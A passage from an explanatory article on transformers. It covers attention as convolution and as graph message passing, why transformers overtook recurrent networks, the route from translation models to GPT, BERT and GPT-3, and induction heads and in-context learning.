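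The proof sets the queries and the content part of the keys to zero, so that only position counts. Each head then gives the pixel at shift δ from the current one the score

−α‖δ − Δ‖²

where Δ is the shift assigned to that head and α controls how sharply it focuses. Multiplied out, this needs only the squared length of δ and its row and column parts, which are the three numbers. As α grows, the softmax puts all the weight on the pixel at shift Δ. An α of 46 is enough in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Each head now copies one neighbour and multiplies it by its own table, and adding up nine heads gives a 3 × 3 convolution.

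Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* that fewer heads are not enough in general when each token is a pixel. They also note that the construction fails if the layer uses only absolute position encodings added to the embeddings, because it needs a part of the attention score that does not depend on content.

The theorem concerns what a layer can do, so Cordonnier and colleagues also trained six-layer attention networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the three-number encoding, the heads in the early layers formed a grid around each pixel, much like a filter, and those in deeper layers spread wider. This network reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a standard convolutional network, but used over five times the compute. Giving the network more freedom did not improve accuracy on this small dataset. Accuracy was 91.8%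 with relative encodings learned from scratch, and 87.1% when the scores also depended on content. Cordonnier and colleagues suspected that the last version's extra parameters made it harder to train.

### Attention as a graph network

*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) treats self-attention as message passing on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. In a graph neural network, each node collects a vector, called a message, from every neighbour and uses the sum of these messages to update its own vector. In self-attention, the tokens are the nodes and every pair is linked. The message from token j to token i is the attention weight αᵢⱼ times j's value, and the feed-forward layer updates token i's vector. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the table of attention weights as a table of links.

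Some graph networks also use attention, but only between nodes that are linked in the data. Joshi shows that their equations are almost identical to the transformer's, apart from which nodes count as neighbours. Linking every node to every other, as a transformer does, helps when nobody knows the right links beforehand. In a protein, for example, parts far apart along the chain can touch once it folds. A graph's known links can still be given to a transformer as a kind of positional encoding, which the network can ignore.

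### What weak assumptions cost

Attention requires only a set of vectors, so a transformer can process any data that can be split into tokens. However, it must learn from examples the structure that other designs build in. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) measured this disadvantage in *ConViT*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared DeiT, an image transformer, with a variant whose first ten of twelve blocks start training as approximate convolutions, using Cordonnier and colleagues' construction. A trainable gate in each head sets how much its attention weights depend on position versus content, so the head can stop acting like a convolution if that fits the data better.

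| Share of ImageNet used for training | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT beat DeiT by 13 points with a twentieth of the data and by 1.5 points with all of it. ConViT was somewhat larger in this comparison, but size doesn't explain the result. With both models at 48 million parameters and a tenth of the data, DeiT scored 47.8% and ConViT 59.7%. Adding attention by relative position alone accounted for 6.8 points of that gain, and the convolutional initialization and trainable gate together accounted for the other 5.1.

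Ordinary attention also became more like convolution on its own. In the first few epochs of training, DeiT's heads in every layer shifted to attending to nearer parts of the image. The upper layers later attended more widely again, while the lower layers stayed local.

Li and colleagues' proof shows that the shortfall on small datasets is not a limit on what attention can compute. They also trained a six-layer network in three ways on CIFAR-100, a small dataset with 100 classes. It reached 69.8% accuracy with attention layers trained from random initialization, and 76.1% with convolutions instead of attention. It reached 78.7% when they trained it with convolutions first, then converted these into attention layers and continued training. The network benefited from the convolutional assumption early in training and from the freedom to depart from it later. With enough pretraining data, image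 transformers can overtake convolutional networks without this convolutional first phase.

The choice of tokens also brings in assumptions. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and attention between all of them would need about 2.5 billion weights per head. Designers therefore cut the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, which gives 196 tokens and about 38,000 weights per head. The same parameters turn each patch into a vector, so the design assumes, as a convolution does, that neighbouring pixels belong together and that the same treatment suits every part of the image. Li and colleagues showed that attention needs 25 heads to reproduce a 5 × 5 convolutional filter when tokens are pixels, but only 9 when they are patches of this size. Splitting text into word pieces similarly decides, before training, which letters the network will handle as a unit.

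Positional encodings are another human choice. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) describe most of them as building in the assumption that nearby words matter more than distant ones. They see this as an exception to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods that learn from data with large amounts of computation beat human-designed knowledge. Rotary encoding imposes the assumption only loosely, and a head can still learn to favour a more distant token.

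## Why did the transformer beat recurrent networks?

GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, scored 24.6 BLEU on English–German after an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations of training. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the base transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of that compute. There are three main explanations for the transformer's lead over recurrent networks. The best supported is that self-attention may run faster on chips that do many calculations at once. The second is that it may make links between distant tokens easier to learn, for which the evidence is direct but thinner. The third is that it may gain more from each increase in compute, which holds against the ordinary LSTM but not against recent recurrent designs.

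### Operations, steps and paths

Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types by the number of operations they need, the number of steps that must run one after another, and the longest path information must travel between two tokens. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token's vector, and k is the width of a convolutional filter. The table omits constant factors.

| Layer | Operations | Steps in sequence | Longest path |
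|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | constant | logₖ n with widely spaced filters, n/k with ordinary ones |
| Self-attention limited to r neighbours | rnd | constant | n/r |

In a sentence of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, attention compares every token with every other. This takes n² comparisons, each of which multiplies d pairs of numbers. A recurrent layer makes only n updates, but each one multiplies the memory by a d × d table of parameters. For 100 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, attention takes 5.1 million operations and recurrence takes 26.2 million, about five times as many. Attention also handles the whole sentence in one step, while the recurrent layer needs 100. Information from the first token reaches the last directly with attention, but passes through 99 updates in the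 recurrent layer.

A recurrent layer needs d/n times as many operations as a self-attention layer, where d is the vector length and n is the number of tokens, so attention needs fewer only when the text is shorter than the vectors. This was usually true of sentences in translation. With vectors of length 512, attention would need ten times as many operations as recurrence at 5,120 tokens. For long inputs, Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each token attend to only r neighbours, which would lengthen the paths between distant tokens.

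Even for short sentences, the fivefold saving overstates the difference between real networks. The formula n²d leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, and those in the feed-forward layer. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, counted all the multiplications in an LSTM layer and a transformer block. By their formulas, with vectors of 512 numbers and 100 tokens, the LSTM layer takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token and the transformer block about 3.3 million. Only 3% of the block's total depends on the length of the text. The transformer's advantage in the table therefore lies in the other two columns, not in doing less arithmetic per layer.

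### Chips that work in parallel

The number of sequential steps matters because a GPU is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. Attention allows this during training, but a recurrent layer has to process tokens in order, which can leave much of the chip idle. Processing many sentences in parallel can keep the chip busy, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many long sequences can be processed together.

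Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that this kind of fit has often decided which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at multiplying large tables of numbers. In the 2000s researchers began training networks on GPUs, chips developed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

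Specialised chips such as Google's TPUs are designed around the same multiplications, which makes unusual designs more expensive to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that uses different operations and runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers optimise for models that already have commercial uses.

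Hooker doesn't discuss transformers, but *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to them. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run, such as diffusion models for text, which refine a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. But "lottery" overstates the role of luck in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product partly because fast code for it already existed, so the transformer suited the chips partly by design.

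Hooker also notes how hard it is to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, came close to testing this for recurrent networks by changing the software instead of the chip. A recurrent layer has to satisfy one equation per token:

hₗ = f(hₗ₋₁, xₗ)

where hₗ is the memory after token l and xₗ is that token's vector. The usual method solves these equations in order. ParaRNN starts with a guess for all the memories at once and measures how far each guess is from satisfying its equation. It then replaces f with a linear approximation near the guess and solves for all the corrections together. This is possible because a chip can combine linear steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 tokens takes about 10 rounds of combining instead of 1,024 steps. Three repetitions of the whole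 procedure were enough for every network in the study.

The method adds arithmetic, and to keep it affordable Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM and the GRU, a smaller relative of the LSTM. Each number in the memory now depends directly only on its own previous value, and feed-forward layers do the mixing. Training ran up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step method. The team then trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the same text:

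| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2, a modern recurrent design that trains in parallel | 8.62 |
| Simplified LSTM | 9.16 |
| Simplified GRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

The LSTM also scored slightly higher than the transformer on most of the multiple-choice tests, although the transformer led by two to four points on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Recurrent layers were competitive once researchers could train them in parallel, which is strong evidence that slow training had held them back. However, Danieli and colleagues placed these layers inside a transformer-like block, with feed-forward layers, residual connections and a short convolution, so the result doesn't extend to the LSTM as researchers used it in 2017.

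### Links between distant tokens

Path length could explain why a recurrent network would make worse predictions than a transformer after both have finished training, which speed can't explain. The correction signal tends to shrink as it travels back through a recurrent layer, a problem that the LSTM's gates ease but don't remove. If each step kept 95% of the signal, only 0.6% would get from token 100 back to token 1, whereas attention gives it a direct route.

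*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with similar numbers of parameters, trained on the same web text in windows of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the window as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. This fits the explanation that transformers are better at linking distant tokens, since more text comes before later tokens. Training speed doesn't explain the gap, because the paper compared finished models.

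However, the LSTM may have failed to learn which distant tokens mattered, or its fixed-size memory may have been too small to hold them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. Recurrent networks can find earlier tokens in some cases. A single layer of Danieli and colleagues' LSTM solved an artificial retrieval task with 100% accuracy, as did a single attention layer, but real text requires much more memory than that task.

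### Does the advantage grow with compute?

The third explanation is that transformers improve faster than recurrent networks as training compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT-led team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

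They described each design with a formula called a scaling law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α shows how quickly the rest falls. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss in a transformer and 14% in an LSTM.

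Setting the two formulas equal shows that, to match the transformer, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

| Point of comparison | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 (perplexity about 200) | 7.9 times |
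| Loss of 4.4 (perplexity about 81) | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017, extrapolated | about 77 times |
| Training budgets of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times |

The 2023 figure is for an early transformer trained with the methods of its time. These ratios look large partly because loss falls slowly with compute. With enough compute for the transformer to reach a loss of 4.4, the formula predicts a loss of about 5.0 for the LSTM, which is a perplexity of roughly 150 instead of 81.

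Gundlach and colleagues also tested changes made to the transformer since 2017. They built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, sine-and-cosine positions and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Most of the later refinements they tested individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Rotary encoding, for example, improved it by 44%. Together the gains stayed under a factor of ten and didn't grow noticeably with compute. The gains also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate effects of the four changes in the retro model predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. In this accounting, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer mattered far more than any later change to the block.

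The comparison measures operations instead of hours, so it leaves out the transformer's better use of GPUs. Speed therefore can't be the whole reason the transformer beat the ordinary LSTM. On the same chip, an LSTM that needs 29 times the compute would also take longer per operation.

### How far the scaling result can be trusted

The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, less than half as many as the 2017 base model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The base translation model took about 16 times more, and the 2023 budget in the table, 1.3 × 10²², is more than 60,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far makes small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the algorithmic progress they covered up to 2023. When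 they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed at the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations. Their estimate of 77 times for 2017 is more reliable because it lies closer to the data and because they cite two earlier estimates, of 60 times and 20 to 50 times.

The baseline is also open to challenge. It was a single LSTM layer without the feed-forward layers and residual connections of a transformer block, so the study compared two whole designs rather than just attention and recurrence. Gundlach and colleagues tried two LSTM layers, which did worse, but they didn't test the stronger recurrent designs from after 2017. Their texts were only 128 tokens long, and during training they cut off the LSTM's error signal after 32 tokens, a standard way to save memory that made it hard for the LSTM to learn connections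 between more distant tokens. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent.

Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, found a similar pattern in speech when they trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound in recordings from home voice assistants. Their LSTM was stronger than the one in the MIT study because it had several layers joined by residual connections. It did better than the transformer at small sizes, but the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so a small-scale comparison would have favored the wrong design for large scale. Halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times more compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times more for the transformer.

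In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues found instead that architecture hardly affected the exponent in translation. But they compared a transformer with a transformer–LSTM hybrid, not a pure LSTM, and measured gains from more data, not more compute. Two designs can learn equally well from each extra sentence even if one needs far more operations to process it. Their result therefore limits how widely the MIT finding applies, but doesn't contradict it.

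### Stronger recurrent networks

The more serious challenge comes from *xLSTM* (2024), which redesigned the LSTM to use the exponential function in its gates. One version also stores its memory as a matrix instead of a vector and removes the connections that fed the previous output back into the gates. Without those connections, a chip can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, as it does with attention.

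*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with standard transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, so the largest were about 240 times the size of the largest in the MIT study. Both designs used feed-forward layers and trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. The exponents from this and the two earlier studies are best compared within each row, because the studies used different data and Beck and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss.

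| Study | Recurrent network | Its exponent | Transformer's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, text | One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| Droppo and Elibol, speech | Several-layer LSTM | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Beck and colleagues, text | xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.050 |

The transformer's exponent was still slightly higher than xLSTM's, but xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. Its layers need less compute than attention on long texts, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best models of both kinds by size, the points fell close to a single line, which means the two designs used their parameters about equally well. xLSTM's advantage grew with the length of the text, as expected from the n² in the attention formula.

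Beck and colleagues include the developers of xLSTM, and they measured only loss, not performance on tasks. Their transformers used full attention on long texts, where it requires the most computation. Even so, their results and those of Danieli and colleagues weaken the case that recurrence itself scales badly. The poor exponent appears in studies of older LSTMs but almost disappears in a recurrent network that trains in parallel and has feed-forward layers.

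Training speed is the best-supported reason the transformer beat recurrent networks in general, because the recurrent designs that caught up had first removed step-by-step training. The ordinary LSTM also handled later tokens less well and probably had a worse scaling exponent. These weaknesses may be connected, since a network that can't use distant context has less to gain from becoming larger. In addition, researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs.

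## How did a translation network become a general language model?

The 2017 paper's one experiment outside translation was on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. A parser divides "the dog chased a cat" into a subject and a predicate, then divides those into smaller phrases. The resulting tree can be written as a string of brackets and labels, so a transformer can produce it just as it produces a German sentence. Researchers score parsers out of 100 with F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it found.

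Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on about 40,000 parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and it scored 91.3 on parsing. On the same data, a recurrent encoder–decoder had scored 88.3 and the Berkeley Parser, a system built for the task, 90.4. Adding about 17 million sentences labelled by existing parsers raised the transformer's score to 92.7. They ran only a few experiments to choose the learning rate, the search settings and the amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. All other settings came from the English–German model. A recurrent design made for parsing had scored higher, reaching 91.7 without extra data and 93.3 in another version, but the transformer came close with almost no adaptation.

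When applied to a new task, the Transformer still needed labelled examples and started from random parameters. Labelled text is scarce and expensive but unlabelled text is plentiful, so the next step was to train on unlabelled text first.

### Pretraining with recurrent networks

Researchers had already used LSTMs to build language models that could be adapted to other tasks. In ULMFiT, published in early 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder trained an LSTM to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on labelled examples of a particular task. ULMFiT cut the error rate by 18–24% compared with the best earlier systems on most of the text-classification datasets they tried.

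ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, appeared at about the same time. It used LSTMs trained to predict words from left to right and right to left, and supplied their vectors as extra inputs to a separate network designed for each task. Adding these vectors beat the best published results on six different tasks, including question answering. Pretraining on raw text therefore predates its use with transformers, and it worked with recurrent networks.

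### Decoder, encoder or both

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, replaced the LSTM with a transformer. Their model, GPT, kept only the decoder. Because it had no source sentence to translate, it didn't need the layers that connect a translation to its source, so each of its 12 blocks contained masked self-attention and a feed-forward layer. They trained it to predict each token from the ones before it, in passages of 512 tokens from more than 7,000 unpublished books.

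Fine-tuning added one small output layer, which turned the last token's vector into scores for the possible answers. It minimised a combined loss:

L = L(task) + 0.5 × L(next token)

Radford and colleagues turned every task into a single string of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the model on the passage and question once with each answer and compared the scores. Their model, GPT, beat the best earlier systems by 8.9 points on choosing the right ending to a story and by 5.7 points on questions from school reading exams. On a dataset of only 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0%, below a recurrent model's 61.7%.

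Google's BERT, released later in 2018, kept only the encoder, in which every token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. Such a network can't learn by predicting the next token, because that token is already in its input. BERT's training therefore hid 15% of the tokens, mostly by replacing them with a mask token, and trained the network to predict them. The network was also trained to predict whether one passage had followed another in the original text.

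T5, which Google released in 2019, kept both the encoder and the decoder. Google trained it by removing short stretches of text from the encoder's input and having the decoder write the missing pieces. T5 also treated every task as turning one text into another, so the same network, loss and output procedure could serve them all. For translation, the input began with an instruction such as "translate English to German", and for classification, the model wrote out the name of the category.

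| Model | Part of the 2017 design | Largest version | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | Decoder | 117 million parameters | Best result on 9 of 12 tasks |
| BERT (2018) | Encoder | 340 million | 80.5 on GLUE, where GPT had scored 72.8 |
| T5 (2019) | Both | 11 billion | 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where people scored 89.8 |

GLUE averages a model's scores on a set of English comprehension tasks, and SuperGLUE is a harder successor. BERT outperformed GPT partly because it was larger and trained on more text. However, a smaller BERT, about the size of GPT, scored 84.6% to GPT's 82.1% on MultiNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another.

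### Why next-token prediction won

Filling in missing text was therefore the better training task for models that would be fine-tuned. The T5 team compared several tasks directly and reached the same conclusion. Most general-purpose models nevertheless use only a decoder and predict the next token, probably for several reasons.

Next-token prediction trains a model to continue a text, which is what writing requires. A model trained to fill gaps between known words, like BERT, has no direct way to do this. Next-token prediction also makes fuller use of each passage. In a 512-token passage, GPT learns from a prediction for every token, while BERT learns from about 77.

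The mask also reduces the compute needed to generate text. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. A decoder can store them in a key-value cache and process only the newest token. In an encoder, each added token would change the vectors of all the others.

The last reason is that a model trained this way can attempt a task without fine-tuning if its input makes the task clear. This became apparent only as the models grew. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers were still unsure whether more data and parameters would make up for the drawbacks of reading in one direction, which BERT had shown.

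### Tasks hidden in ordinary text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explained why predicting text might teach a model to do other things. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks such as translation. For example, an article might quote a French sentence, then add "which translates as" and the English version. A model that predicts the English words well has translated the quotation from French.

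The argument can also be made more formally. A translation exercise can be written as a string containing an instruction, an English text, and then its French translation. The loss for the exercise is the next-token loss on the French part, so a model that predicted every part of such strings as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Whether training gets near that point is a practical question. In preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

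Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and the same basic design as GPT, with normalisation moved to the start of each layer. Its training text came from 8 million web pages to which users of the forum site Reddit had linked, keeping only links with at least three upvotes or so. The researchers tested it on tasks with no fine-tuning, which they called zero-shot testing:

- On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and requires at least 50 tokens of context, it got 63.2% right, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier system. GPT-2's smallest version, with 117 million parameters, got 46.0%.
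- On questions about a document, it scored an F1 of 55, where people score 89. It often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.
- On summarising news articles, it barely beat picking three sentences at random.
- On translation, it scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English and 5 from English to French, although the team had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

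Copying from the training data explains little of GPT-2's accuracy on the LAMBADA benchmark. Removing every test passage that overlapped with the training text lowered it only from 63.2% to 62.9%. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would at first release only a much smaller version of the model because of concerns about malicious use.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was a decoder with 96 blocks and 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and it could take in 2,048 tokens at once. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and tested it with no examples of a task, with one, and with a few dozen placed in the input:

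| Test | No examples | One example | A few dozen | Best system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

GPT-3 could take up a task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. This worked much better on some tasks than others. Given examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of those with four digits. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

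### The induction head

The best-understood mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next.

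This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is A B C A. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the current token's vector. Because of the residual connection, the vector still holds the original token too. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the information about predecessors.

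| Position | Token | Predecessor, added by the earlier head | Matches the query from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The softmax therefore puts most of the weight on position 2. The value there encodes B, and the induction head copies it into the last token's vector, so the model's output layer gives B a higher probability. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this, because each key contains only its own token and position.

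The rule works for any A and B, including names that never occurred in training, but it can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both previous times.

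Some models produce the same behaviour with a different mechanism. In GPT-2, which adds positional encodings to its embeddings, there is evidence that an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and that the induction head then attends to the position after it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a version that averages over every earlier match. If B followed A three times and C followed it once, the head's output reflects those proportions, so the model can estimate how likely each continuation is.

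### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context improves the model's predictions.

Part of their evidence comes from tracking 34 models during training. In those with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with a single layer developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. This evidence is only correlational.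 Networks may first learn to combine their layers in the same period as the heads form, which would make other mechanisms possible too. For the large models, the team also had only about 15 snapshots of training.

A second experiment changed the architecture. The team let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where α is a learned number for that head and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A head with this change needs no help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. This is stronger evidence than timing, though the effect was smaller in larger models.

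The strongest evidence comes from removing heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing them greatly reduced in-context learning, but the two kinds of layer may work together, so the loss doesn't show how much a head contributes alone. The researchers did not run this test on their large models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there rested on correlation and an analogy with small models.

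Some heads in large models do more than copy. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, it also attended to the word in the earlier versions that corresponded to the next word of the translation. On lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and the second an animal or a fruit, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. In these cases the heads appear to match similar meanings instead of identical tokens, but a few chosen examples can't show how common this is.

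### What later work changed

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the proposal on few-shot tasks, in which the input gives 10 worked examples and then a new question. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, which hide the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

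Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing the function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. Removing the induction heads seemed to matter too, but some of them also score highly as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed only the induction heads that were not top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when they lost random heads.

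The disagreement comes largely from how each team measured in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated Olsson and colleagues' comparison of early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models grew. The two measures therefore capture different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split within texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with the length of the text.

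The two kinds of head may also be connected in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change later, but saw none change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction makes the more abstract function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

Other experiments support the idea that induction heads are important for following patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, while removing as many other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three induction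 heads left a model almost unable to detect repeated patterns, but it kept some of its ability on tasks that depended on meaning.

Attention does not do the copying alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the strongest induction head from a model with 70 million parameters lowered its score on a copying task by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward layer in the same block lowered it by 2.16. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the copying mechanism is more complex in larger models with many layers, though it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

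### In-context lookup without attention

If in-context learning needed attention, the architecture would explain much of what GPT-3 could do. State space models, a family of recurrent designs that are trained in parallel and include Mamba, offer a way to test whether it does.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the right continuation is 3. Each sequence contained 32 pairs. The table gives the average probability that each network assigned to the right answer, for vectors of two lengths.

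| Design | 32 numbers | 256 numbers | How it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% | Induction across two layers |
| Based, a hybrid of short convolutions and a simplified form of attention | 92.0% | 98.5% | Induction across two layers |
| Mamba | 74.4% | 90.3% | Retrieval within one layer |
| Hyena, built on long convolutions | 0.1% | 29.9% | Retrieval within one layer |
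| H3, an earlier state space model | 0.2% | 1.0% | Did not learn the task |

To find out how each network worked, the team replaced one letter in the input so that the network could no longer answer. They then restored the original internal vectors one token at a time. In the transformer, restoring the vector at the number 3 recovered the right answer, so the network had already stored the link between C and 3 there. In Mamba, only restoring the final C helped, so the link did not reach that token until the question came.

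Mamba also applies a short convolution, four tokens wide, to each layer's input. When Arora and colleagues cut the width to one token or removed the convolution, Mamba failed the task completely. The convolution links each letter to a nearby token, as a previous-token head does, and the recurrent part then does the retrieval. On a harder task where linked tokens could be far apart, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer method like the transformer's. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also found that Mamba recognises repeated sequences, but needs more context than a transformer to do so.

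Attention may do better at this because it can search earlier tokens by their content. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) mathematically analyzes simplified networks that learn a simple numerical relationship from a stream of examples. When the network must find an earlier item by its content, softmax attention can compare the query with every token it has kept. A state space model must keep each candidate separate in its memory, and it needs exponentially longer vectors to learn as quickly. When the needed item is always at a fixed distance, the advantage reverses, and the state space model needs less memory. Experiments with standard transformers and Mamba-2 showed the same tendencies.

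### Objective or architecture?

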